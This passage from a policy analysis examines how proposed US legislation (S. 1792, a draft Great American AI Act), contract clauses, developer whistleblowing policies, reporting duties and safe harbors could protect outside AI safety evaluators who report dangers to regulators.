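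The bill also leaves out violations of state law. The biologist's best argument in California is that the developer's safety report may breach SB 53, but such a breach would not count under S. 1792 unless the report also broke a federal rule, such as the ban on misleading investors. Gitau and colleagues would add state AI laws and name state attorneys general as recipients of disclosures. Naming them may be unnecessary, because the bill already lists "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without requiring a federal one.

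### Secrets and security

Frontier developers seem to have said little publicly about S. 1792. The Office of Sen. Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 organisations that signed a letter backing it, including whistleblower, consumer and AI safety groups but no developer. The industry's objections would probably resemble those raised over SB 53, when companies worried about trade secrets and trade groups complained of overlapping rules. In his office's *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During a Starting Point Interview*, Grassley replies to business that he supports pro-growth policies and that the government is "legitimately a referee within the free enterprise system".

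The bill partly addresses concerns about trade secrets. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain people at the whistleblower's employer, but not to rivals or journalists. It also protects only a "lawful act", so it would not protect a tester who broke into a developer's systems to collect evidence. Other federal laws make it a crime for agency staff to leak a company's trade secrets and let agencies withhold those secrets from public records requests.

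Reports to Congress are the most likely to leak, because congressional offices have passed whistleblowers' material to the press before and the bill has no rules on how anyone must handle a report. LawAI's idea of a designated secure office would help if testers sent the technical details to that office and could still tell Congress that a problem exists.

Another objection is that a tester might create a security risk by taking dangerous prompts home to show an official. She seldom needs to, because she can name the test that the model failed, and the official can ask the developer for the records. The bill might also improve security, because it protects people who report that a model would be easy to steal, and evaluators who work inside a developer may notice such weaknesses.

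The objection would be stronger if Congress adopted another proposal by Gitau and colleagues, to protect public disclosures under conditions much like those in the EU Directive. But Congress could protect outside testers without adopting that proposal, and a bill that did both would be easier to attack.

### From complaint to court

Under S. 1792, a whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor, which would follow the procedure in the 2000 aviation law, including the contributing-factor test. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless her own bad faith had caused the delay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

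A tester might have only 90 days to file a complaint with the department, because S. 1792 seems to adopt that limit from the aviation law. Gitau and colleagues describe the bill's time limit as six years, but that limit applies to the later lawsuit, which she can bring only after filing the complaint. A tester who waits to see whether the developer will invite her to test its next model could therefore miss the 90-day deadline.

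The procedure offers some defence against opportunistic claims. The Labor Department must dismiss a complaint that makes no initial showing that the person's report contributed to the alleged retaliation. It must also stop investigating if the company shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Someone who complains in bad faith may have to pay up to $1,000 of the company's legal fees, which is too little to deter many people. But the department does not seem lenient, since it dismissed most of the early complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same procedure.

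Reports that a tester makes as part of her job are a harder problem. S. 1792 protects reports to a supervisor, so a freelancer's routine findings could all be protected. She would still have to show that one of them contributed to the developer's decision.

Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of her report, unless the employer proves otherwise. California has a similar rule. The presumption works well for an engineer who reports a danger once in her career, but if a red-teamer files findings every week, the end of almost any contract would be presumed retaliatory. Congress could avoid this by applying the presumption only to reports that go beyond a tester's assignment, such as those to an agency, to Congress or to the developer's directors.

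### Whom the bill would restrain

S. 1792 defines an employer as anyone in commerce who "pays any compensation" to a covered individual in exchange for work. A developer that pays a freelancer (position A) $100 an hour would therefore be her employer under the bill. She would not have to pass California's ABC test, and she could report a danger even if it broke no law. This would be a large improvement for freelancers outside New York.

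The definition works much less well for people paid by someone other than the developer. A researcher at an evaluation organisation is strictly a "covered individual", because she is an employee, but the developer is not her employer. Gitau and colleagues write that she is not a covered individual in relation to the developer. The bill would stop her own organisation from dismissing her for reporting the developer, which New York's law probably does not do, but it would not clearly stop the developer from retaliating against her.

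An outside tester can argue that the bill protects her from a developer that doesn't employ her. The bill forbids an employer to discriminate "directly or indirectly" against "a covered individual", and does not expressly require that the employer be the individual's own. A developer is an employer because it pays its own staff, and it indirectly changes a tester's working conditions if it gets her removed from a project. This argument resembles the one available under Sarbanes-Oxley, but the word "indirectly" makes it slightly stronger.

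The argument would work best for an employee of a vendor (B) or a paid evaluation organisation (C) if the developer had asked for that employee by name to be removed. It is weaker for someone in position D, such as the biologist, because the developer pays neither her nor her organisation, and she would keep her job and salary if the access agreement ended.

The organisation itself (E) would probably have no claim, even if the developer paid it. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another federal statute meant a human being. A researcher with only public access (F) would also have no claim, unless perhaps the developer paid her for finding security flaws.

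Unpaid testers who deal directly with a developer are harder to classify. Labenz worked without a fee, so it is not clear that OpenAI would have been his employer. But "any compensation" is broad, and a tester who received free use of OpenAI's models could point out that OpenAI itself counts free use as compensation.

### What back pay is worth to an outside tester

S. 1792 offers reinstatement, double back pay, interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. These remedies suit a salaried engineer. But a freelancer working 20 hours a week at $100 an hour would lose only $20,000 if a developer canceled her contract with ten weeks left. If the court treated her fees as pay, she could recover $40,000 plus interest and costs. That might make a lawsuit worthwhile for her, but it would be a trivial expense for a large developer.

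An unpaid tester would get nothing from double back pay, so she would have to rely on compensation for other losses, such as a grant that depended on the project, or on the bill's final category, "any other appropriate remedy". A court could in theory order the developer to restore her access, but judges are usually reluctant to make unwilling parties work together, and the model she was testing might be out of date by then.

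Gitau and colleagues propose two remedies that would matter more to her:

- **Fines.** The Department of Labor could fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is $5 million, whatever the tester earned. The money would go to the government, but the threat would still deter retaliation.
- **Early court orders.** A court could preserve the tester's position while the case continued, once there was reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. Gitau and colleagues describe the bill as offering relief only after a whistleblower wins. But the aviation procedure already lets the department order temporary reinstatement after an initial finding, so employees may have this protection anyway. A tester who has no job to return to would need an order that preserved her access.

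They also propose prison terms of up to one year for individuals who knowingly retaliate, or up to five years if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. This seems unwise if the law also covers ending voluntary testing. A manager might reasonably choose not to invite an evaluator if the arrangement could later expose her to prosecution.

### The amendment to the defence bill

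In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to attach whistleblower protections to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress usually treats as must-pass. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved and released its version (Siegel, 2026, *Senate releases NDAA with permitting amendment*), so the two senators needed the full Senate to add their text. The Congressional Record for 24 June lists their proposal, amendment 6115, among more than 230 that senators submitted that day. The amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which here means only that the Senate could take it up later.

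Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those in S. 1792, but also credit it with extending protection to contractors and providing meaningful remedies. Neither point distinguishes it from S. 1792, which already names independent contractors and offers double back pay. If the two texts are as close as they suggest, the amendment would help freelancers but do no more for the biologist than S. 1792 does.

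It is unconfirmed whether the Senate voted on the amendment or whether the final defence bill contains it. S. 1792 itself was still with the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, and it is unconfirmed whether the committee has acted since. Like S. 4631, the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

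### The draft Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, dated 2 June 2026. It would regulate frontier developers, protect whistleblowers and suspend some state laws. The draft has no bill number, and it is unconfirmed whether its sponsors have formally introduced it.

Its whistleblower section, section 113, copies S. 1792's definitions of a covered individual and an employer, so it treats the six positions the same way S. 1792 does. The two bills differ in what people can report. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 113 as covering reports of "a violation of federal AI law", which suggests that it would not protect reports of a danger that breaks no such law.

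The text is broader than that summary, because it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" described in two paragraphs of the federal Whistleblower Protection Act. One covers violations of any law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and the other covers people who refuse to obey an order to break a law. A developer could reply that those paragraphs concern government employees, but section 113 is aimed at private companies, so that reading would leave the words with almost no effect.

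If courts accepted the broader reading, the draft would be better than S. 1792 for a tester who wanted to report a danger, because she would not have to consider how the developer had responded. The words "any law" might also cover SB 53. Congress could remove the doubt by listing the protected subjects in section 113. The draft also omits S. 1792's protection for people who report that a model could be stolen, which Congress could restore.

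### Licensed auditors

The draft does more for outside testing through section 112, which would create a new kind of auditor called an independent verification organization (IVO). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Department of Commerce, would license these auditors after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry. Within a year, every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one, with further audits every six months. The process would work as follows:

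1. The developer gives the auditor the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer may impose confidentiality rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and business information.
2. The auditor judges whether the developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework controls catastrophic risks well enough.
3. The auditor reports to the Center and describes any important limits on its access. A senior official at the auditor certifies that the report omits nothing material.
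4. If later information undermines the auditor's conclusions, it must tell the Center within seven days.
5. If the developer's failure to comply with section 112 creates an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must also tell the Attorney General within seven days.

A developer that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. An evaluation organisation working under these rules would be in a much stronger position than one with a voluntary access agreement, because it would have a right to see what it needed and nobody could call its legally required reports to the government a breach of confidence. The duty to warn the Attorney General would apply to a dangerous model only if the developer had also broken the audit rules, so the regular reports to the Center would cover more of the risk.

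The Center would also need people who can understand those reports. According to Trahan's office, the proposal would give it a budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above normal government rates. This could ease the shortage of expertise that might otherwise leave a tester's warning unread or misunderstood.

Section 112 does not forbid a developer from replacing an auditor whose findings it dislikes. The Center could order another audit to check the results, and could revoke the licence of an auditor that approved unsafe models, so a lenient auditor would take some risk. But an honest auditor could still lose a client and have no claim. The draft gives auditors immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, but not from a developer's claim that they disclosed too much.

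An auditor's own staff would be better protected. If a manager removed an alarming result from a report, an employee could tell the Center, and section 113 would forbid the auditor to dismiss her for it. Unlicensed testing organisations would gain nothing from section 112. METR or Apollo might apply for a licence, but the Center would have to decide whether free computing and other support from developers compromised their independence.

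### What the draft would do to state laws

The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), this would cover the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois could not begin its annual audits in 2028, but the federal audits would replace them.

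General whistleblower laws, including California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740, would remain in force. But if SB 53's duties no longer applied, section 1102.5 would not protect someone who reported a breach of them. The draft would make up for part of this loss by creating federal duties, since section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law. Developers would have to publish risk assessments when they released a new model, and large developers would have to follow a published safety framework.

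It is less clear whether SB 53's own whistleblower section would survive under the draft. The section governs how companies treat their employees, which suggests that it should, but it applies only to frontier developers. The draft also leaves states free to regulate what happens after a model is released, so California might be able to keep enforcing its ban on misleading safety statements about released models. The courts would probably have to settle both questions.

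The state-law ban, the transparency duties and the audits would all end after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since the first audit would be due a year after the law passed, the audit system would operate for only about two years. The whistleblower section has no end date, but fewer federal AI rules would support it once the other provisions expired.

### The July 2026 amendments

Gitau and colleagues published their suggested changes to S. 1792 in July 2026. Three of them concern whom the bill protects and restrains:

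- **Organisations.** The bill would protect a "person", which in federal law usually includes companies and nonprofits, and not only an "individual".
- **Access agreements.** It would protect anyone to whom an employer had given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement.
- **Influence.** The ban on retaliation would apply to any entity that could influence the protected person's work for the developer under a written contract, whether or not it paid her.

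They would also let these newly protected people go straight to federal court if complaining to the Department of Labor would not be suitable. This makes sense for an evaluation organisation, which has no employment dispute for the department to investigate.

The table shows what each change would add if the tester had made a protected report and the developer then retaliated.

| Position | S. 1792 as introduced | Protecting organisations | Covering access agreements | Restraining anyone with influence |
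|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: freelancer | Protected | Helps if the developer pays her through her own company | Little | Little |
| B: vendor's employee | Arguable | Nothing | Little | Would restrain the developer if a written contract gave it influence over her work |
| C: employee of a paid evaluation organisation | Arguable | Nothing | Little | Would restrain the developer |
| D: employee of an unpaid evaluation organisation | Probably not protected | Nothing | Confirms that the bill is meant to protect her | Would restrain the developer |
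| E: the organisation | Probably not protected | Helps if the developer pays it | Makes an unpaid organisation a protected person | Would restrain the developer even if it pays nothing |
| F: researcher with public access | Not protected | Nothing | Nothing, unless she gets non-public access | Nothing |

The change to the definition of "employer" is the most important. Gitau and colleagues present it as a parallel amendment, but without it an evaluator's researcher could be protected but able to sue only her own organisation. The change on access agreements matters most for unpaid organisations and for people like Labenz, who might have qualified if he had signed a written agreement.

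The wording on access agreements is also too broad. Developers let business customers, including Labenz's company, try unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. Under the proposed wording, such a customer could claim retaliation if it complained about a model and then lost early access, even if nobody had asked it to test for safety. Congress could limit the clause to people who receive access to test a model or review its safety. California's July 2025 draft of SB 53 set a similar limit by covering contractors only if they worked on catastrophic risk.

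If Congress thought calling the developer an employer was too drastic, it could adapt an idea from S. 4631, the bill on federal contractors. The Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) aims, among other things, to protect whistleblowers "when a Federal employee orders a reprisal". A similar rule could forbid a developer to ask a vendor or evaluation organisation to punish a tester. This would help a tester whom the developer named for removal, but not an organisation that lost its access.

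Gitau and colleagues also propose a ban, modelled on the securities regulator's Rule 21F-17, on contracts that impede protected reports. Combined with the wider definitions, the ban would stop a developer from using an access agreement to prevent an evaluator from contacting a federal agency. It would burden developers little, since they could still forbid publication, and it would remove the greatest legal risk to the biologist's organisation.

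### Ending a voluntary arrangement

Even with all three changes, the biologist might lose. S. 1792 forbids discrimination only in the "terms and conditions of employment" or of work as an independent contractor. An unpaid evaluation organisation has neither relationship with the developer, and Gitau and colleagues do not propose to change that phrase. A sympathetic judge might read it broadly, reasoning that Congress would not have covered evaluators under a ban that could never apply to them. A safer bill would expressly forbid a developer to end, reduce or refuse to renew someone's access because of a protected report.

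Developers could object that they never promised to keep the evaluator, and that a law treating every expired agreement as suspicious would turn a favour into a permanent obligation.

But American courts have handled similar claims against public bodies. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a teacher could challenge a public college's refusal to renew his one-year contract if the college had acted because he criticised it, even if he had no right to renewal. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court extended similar protection to independent contractors, in the case of a rubbish haulier who had criticised a Kansas county. These decisions show that a court can ask why an arrangement ended without requiring it to continue, though they rest on the Constitution's protection of free speech and do not bind private companies.

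Proof would be easier in some situations. If the developer ends an agreement early, the agreed end date shows what the evaluator lost. If it reduces access halfway through, the evaluator can compare her access before and after her report. Non-renewal is harder, but a court could look at how the developer treated other evaluators. If the developer kept three evaluation organisations and dropped only the one that had gone to a regulator, it should have to explain the difference.

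A developer that has never worked with an organisation should be free not to invite it. In *Umbehr*, the Court similarly declined to decide whether its rule protected people bidding for a first contract. The July changes would also not cover a second developer that avoided the organisation after hearing about its report, unless that developer had influence over the work in question.

Suppose Congress has adopted the July changes and added the words about access. The biologist tells the Attorney General that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon and that the developer left this out of its safety report. A month later, the developer ends the access agreement halfway through its term and cites security. She and her organisation could both sue. They would need to show that her report contributed to the decision, perhaps by pointing to the timing, and the developer would have to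 prove that it would have ended the agreement anyway. The developer might well win if it could show that the organisation had mishandled a password, but probably not if it had let other evaluators off with a warning for the same mistake.

She would still recover no back pay. The organisation might recover a grant it had lost along with the project, and a court might order the developer to restore access for the rest of the agreed term. This remedy is modest, but today she has no clear claim against the developer.

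### Whether developers would grant less access

All these changes would make it riskier for a developer to give an evaluator access. A developer that never grants access can hardly be sued for withdrawing it, so a broader law might protect fewer evaluators. This objection deserves more weight than the one about trade secrets, because most outside testing today depends on voluntary access.

There is little evidence on this question. European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given some evaluators more access since then. But the companies had promised to do so after the attack on Hugging Face, and many of the evaluators work in the United States, where the European law may not cover them. The older American laws on nuclear power and aviation do not settle the question either, because companies in those industries cannot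 do without inspections.

The draft Great American AI Act suggests a way around the problem. If large developers must admit an auditor, they cannot avoid liability by keeping out all outside testers. A ban on retaliation could then protect the auditor with little risk that the auditor would lose all access. Developers could still refuse additional evaluators, and some probably would.

If Congress widened S. 1792 without requiring audits, developers would probably keep working with the best-known organisations, such as METR, since people would notice if they disappeared from safety reports. New and small organisations would be more exposed, because a developer could decline to give them a first agreement and outsiders might never know they had asked.

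## Protection through contracts, reporting duties, safe harbors and funding

A broader S. 1792 could take years to pass, and it might lead developers to invite fewer evaluators. Without it, developers can still make binding promises to outside testers, and donors can pay for lawyers or for the testing itself. A legislature could also require testers to report serious dangers, instead of only protecting those who choose to.

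### Clauses in access agreements

An evaluation organisation can ask for much of what the bills in Congress leave out when it negotiates an access agreement. In plain words, a good clause might read:

> If the evaluator or any of its staff reasonably believes that a model creates a serious danger to the public, or that the developer is hiding one, they may tell a government body in confidence, without the developer's consent or advance notice to the developer. They will disclose only what that body needs to understand the danger. The developer will not end, reduce or refuse to renew access, or ask for anyone's removal, because of the report. If the developer ends access early, it will give its reason in writing, and a neutral reviewer whom both sides chose in advance will decide within 14 days whether that reason is genuine. If it is not, the developer will restore access or pay the remaining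 cost of the project. The evaluator's staff may enforce this clause themselves.

The clause covers danger as well as lawbreaking, so a tester would not have to identify a law the developer had broken. The written reason would give her evidence she might otherwise never see, and the reviewer could decide while the model was still new. The last sentence matters because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and a researcher at an evaluation organisation often has no contract with the developer.

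Suppose the biologist's organisation has this clause in a six-month agreement. She reports the missing test result to California's Attorney General, and the developer ends access after two months, citing security. If the reviewer finds that the developer excused similar lapses by other evaluators, the organisation gets its access back or can claim the cost of the remaining four months.

A freelancer (position A) could put the clause in her own contract, and it would also suit evaluation organisations and their staff (C to E), whether or not the developer pays them. Vendors' staff (B) depend on the vendor to ask for it, and a vendor that relies on one client, as Appen did on Google, would probably not risk asking. A researcher with only public access (F) has to accept the same terms of service as any customer.

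The main obstacle to contractual protection is bargaining power, because a developer can refuse a clause against retaliation and invite another evaluator. No evaluator seems to have announced that it has such a clause. A contract with one developer also cannot stop other developers from avoiding an evaluator they consider troublesome.

Evaluators could bargain better if they all insisted on the same terms, such as those in AEF-1, a standard written by members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities and helped write the standard, explains in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* how it applies AEF-1. It never accepts payment that depends on its results, and it controls its own methods and analysis. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they have no authority to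 hide unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

A right to publish can make whistleblowing unnecessary. If the biologist's organisation had published its own report when the model came out, anyone could have noticed that the developer's report omitted a result. But SecureBio's published practices don't cover reports to regulators or what happens if a developer ends access early. The Forum could add both to its standard.

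OpenAI's terms give it more control than SecureBio's principles suggest. In its answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI wrote that results from pre-release testing are under NDA or need its prior approval. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each have the final say over what appears in their own safety reports. SecureBio has nevertheless published independently on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and METR has written that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. It is unclear what an evaluator could do if OpenAI refused to approve an alarming result.

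### What developers promise in their own policies

Some developers already promise to protect outside testers in their whistleblowing policies rather than in contracts. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers its employees, its "extended workforce" and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". That clearly includes freelancers, vendors' staff and paid evaluators. Unpaid evaluators could argue that they provide a service too.

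As written, the policy is broader than most of the American statutes. It covers any good-faith concern that a model could harm society, even if nobody has broken a law. It defines retaliation as "any adverse action", which could include withdrawing access. Testers may also go to Congress, California's Attorney General or another authority without telling OpenAI first.

Labenz would probably have qualified as someone providing services, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that people can report to a board member. But the policy also treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as misconduct, so OpenAI could still have cited his conversations with outsiders as its reason for removing him.

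According to a footnote, the extended workforce should first report misconduct to their own employer if it is not an emergency and does not involve OpenAI's employees. The footnote is separate from the rules on AI safety concerns, so a vendor's red-teamer can probably report a dangerous model directly to OpenAI. Having to go to her employer first would be a bad rule for her, because the employer may want to keep its client happy.

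The Future of Life Institute scored companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. The table gives its scores on three criteria that matter to outside testers, for the five American companies it assessed.

| Company | Range of people protected | NDAs cannot block safety reports | Protects reports of hidden safety results or misled evaluators | Main policy public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 9 | 10 | Yes |
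| OpenAI | 7 | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 9 | 10 | No |
| Meta | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A score of zero may mean only that the institute found no information. The high marks for Google DeepMind and Meta rest largely on the companies' own survey answers, and testers can't rely on policies they have no way to read. However, Google's public code of conduct does extend its promise of no retaliation to the extended workforce.

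The biologist wants to report that a test result is missing from a public safety document, which is the issue OpenAI scored low on. Her report might still qualify under OpenAI's policy, because the policy's examples of safety concerns include gaps in red-teaming and launch processes. OpenAI's compliance team could pass her report to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI describes this process as a check on whether the right people decided with enough information, not as a formal investigation.

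It is doubtful that anyone could enforce these promises. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and no employment contract disclaims them. It has asked companies to clarify whether their policies create such rights, and it wants them to name the people who hold them. An evaluation organisation could solve the problem by adding a sentence to its access agreement that makes the developer's whistleblowing policy part of the contract and lets the evaluator's staff enforce it. A developer would find it awkward to refuse to be bound by a policy it had published.

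Without that sentence, a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI reported no specific deadlines for handling complaints. OpenAI's January 2026 policy aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally promises an update within 30. Rivalry may encourage such improvements. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* presented one of OpenAI's updates as outdoing Anthropic's policy. But the Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds.

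People who use official internal channels can also face retaliation. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than external reporting, because most people probably complain to their own company first.

### Duties to report

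A developer can blame a tester who chooses to report to a regulator. If the law required her to report, the developer would have less reason to blame her, because it would have known about the duty when it gave her access and could expect any replacement to report too.

Brundage (2026) observes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate financial statements do. American law already gives the auditors of those statements a duty of this kind, in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. It works in stages:

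1. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act at a public company must work out whether the act probably happened and how it would affect the accounts.
2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor must tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard report as a result.
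4. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over the findings in such a report. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

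The procedure gives the company a chance to correct the problem or report itself, but prevents the board from withholding a warning from the government. Under a rule like section 10A, Labenz would have known within days whether anyone had told the government about his concerns.

Auditors have seldom used the last steps. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted about 30 such reports to the SEC between 1996 and the spring of 2003. Companies may usually have fixed the problem once the audit committee knew. But those years included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, so auditors probably also avoided reaching the conclusion that would have forced them to report. They depended on the companies for fees, and the trigger left them much room for judgement.

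Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. They have broad immunity when they report, and regulators can punish them for missing a suspicious transaction, so they have reason to over-report. They file more than four million reports a year, far more than investigators can examine closely. An AI reporting duty that is vague about what must be reported could similarly produce more reports than the few officials who understand the subject can review.

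A version of section 10A for AI testing would need five things:

- **A trigger that does not depend on illegality.** The developer and evaluator could agree before testing which results count as alarming. The duty would apply if the model produced one and the developer released it without adequate safeguards, or left the result out of its safety report.
- **A capable recipient.** The report should go to an office that can repeat the test and keep dangerous details secure.
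- **Immunity from confidentiality claims.** Section 10A protects what an auditor concludes. An AI rule should also state that neither an evaluation organisation nor its staff can be sued for passing on the information.
- **A reason for developers to admit evaluators anyway.** Like a ban on retaliation, a reporting duty would work best alongside compulsory audits, such as those by the independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the draft Great American AI Act.
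- **An explanation when an evaluator leaves.** When a public company changes its auditor, it has four business days to tell the SEC, and it must disclose recent disagreements. The former auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account.

The rule on departing auditors deserves more attention from AI legislators than it seems to have had. If developers had to report whenever an evaluator's access ends early, and let the evaluator comment, they would find it harder to punish an evaluator quietly. The rule would also work for voluntary testing and would cost little.

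Reporting duties suit evaluation organisations better than individuals. A freelancer who faced a fine for failing to report would have to judge the danger alone, possibly without a lawyer, and might turn down the work. If the duty fell on the organisation, its staff would benefit without risking a fine. Developers have accepted little duty to report. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Google DeepMind told the institute that it "aims" to share information with governments if a model poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not reduced.

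### Safe harbors for independent researchers

A researcher with only public access needs permission to probe a product in ways that its terms of service forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers grant this permission through legal and technical safe harbors. Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned, was one of the paper's 23 authors.

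Under a safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws (the legal part), and not to suspend their accounts (the technical part). Researchers need both promises, because a developer can end their work by suspending their accounts even if it never sues.

The technical half is harder to put into practice, because a red-teamer's questions about nerve agents look just like those of someone planning to use them. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a developer could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide in advance which researchers may test, which prevents interruptions but favours people with the right connections. Alternatively, the developer could explain each suspension and offer a proper appeal. This option is open to anyone, though a researcher might lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

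The paper says that fear of suspension leads some researchers to study milder attacks and to share their findings only with close contacts. The evidence is informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, who have an obvious interest in the protection. The effect is plausible, but these discussions don't show how common it is.

Companies have been slow to protect outside evaluators. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to relax some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. Anthropic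 is a HackerOne customer, but it is unconfirmed whether it or any other frontier developer has adopted the safe harbor.

Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, a researcher who shows that a chatbot helps users make poisons may not have found a security flaw in the ordinary sense. The policy also does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account.

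A safe harbor's conditions can discourage reports to officials. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's disclosure rules, which bar researchers from telling "a third party or … the public" about a vulnerability without notice. Anthropic adds that it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. That is sensible for publication, but a regulator is also a third party, so the rule could apply to confidential reports to government. Developers should state that researchers will never lose safe harbor for making such reports.

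Even a perfect safe harbor would do little for testers in positions A to E, because it protects the act of testing and they already have the developer's permission to test. A developer that declines to give a freelancer more work has neither sued her nor suspended her account, so it has kept its promise. It would also keep its promise if it ended an evaluation organisation's access to an unreleased model, since Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for products already on the market. A safe harbor could be valuable to the biologist, but only if she repeated her test on the public version of the model. The developer then could not lawfully or practically stop her from checking whether the danger was still there.

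### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator can more easily risk annoying a developer if someone else pays her salary. In its survey answers, OpenAI listed only METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency. It left Apollo Research, SecureBio and the cybersecurity firm Irregular off both lists. It reported no governance ties with any of the six. Google DeepMind said in the same survey that it pays evaluators for their time, checks their independence and never makes payment depend on their conclusions. Such a payment rule prevents a developer from buying a particular result, but an evaluator may still want to please the developer in the hope of another contract.

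Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the initial money. This would give any single developer less power over an evaluator. But if the developers ran the fund together, they would still share an interest in lenient evaluators, so the fund's managers should be independent of them.

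Independent funding protects evaluators less if the developer still chooses who tests. A fund could also assign evaluators at random, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. That would be harder in AI because few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks, but the fund could list, for example, three qualified organisations for each subject and draw one by lot for each new model. Each would have a one-in-three chance of the next project, whatever it had written about the last. Nobody seems to have tried this with frontier models, and developers would have to agree, or be required by law, to admit whichever organisation the fund picked.

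Long-term grants are simpler. Suppose an evaluation organisation spends $4 million a year and earns $1 million of it from one developer. If it lost that client after reporting a danger, a grant arranged in advance could replace the income for two years, letting it keep its staff while it found other work. The biologist's organisation tests for free, so losing access would cost it no fees, but a grant could pay her to study released models instead. Grants would also make organisations dependent on donors, though, and a donor who owned shares in a developer might exert the same pressure the grant was meant to remove.

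More funding cannot quickly increase the number of evaluators. According to OpenAI's survey answers, METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly because it had limited capacity and was prioritising a longer project with OpenAI. If a developer dropped one specialist organisation, the others might be too busy to replace it.

### Lawyers and confidential experts

Legal support is the only help described here that an individual tester can get without the agreement of a developer, an employer or a legislature. Ganz and Koch's guide describes three services from AIWI. Its Contact Hub directs people to specialised lawyers and financial support, often free of charge. AIWI also offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers. Its Third Opinion service lets people put questions anonymously to independent technical experts without revealing confidential information. The person asking and AIWI choose the experts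 together.

AIWI designed these services for "insiders" at frontier AI companies. An evaluator working inside a developer seems to fit that description, but a vendor's rater in another country should check whether they qualify before relying on the services.

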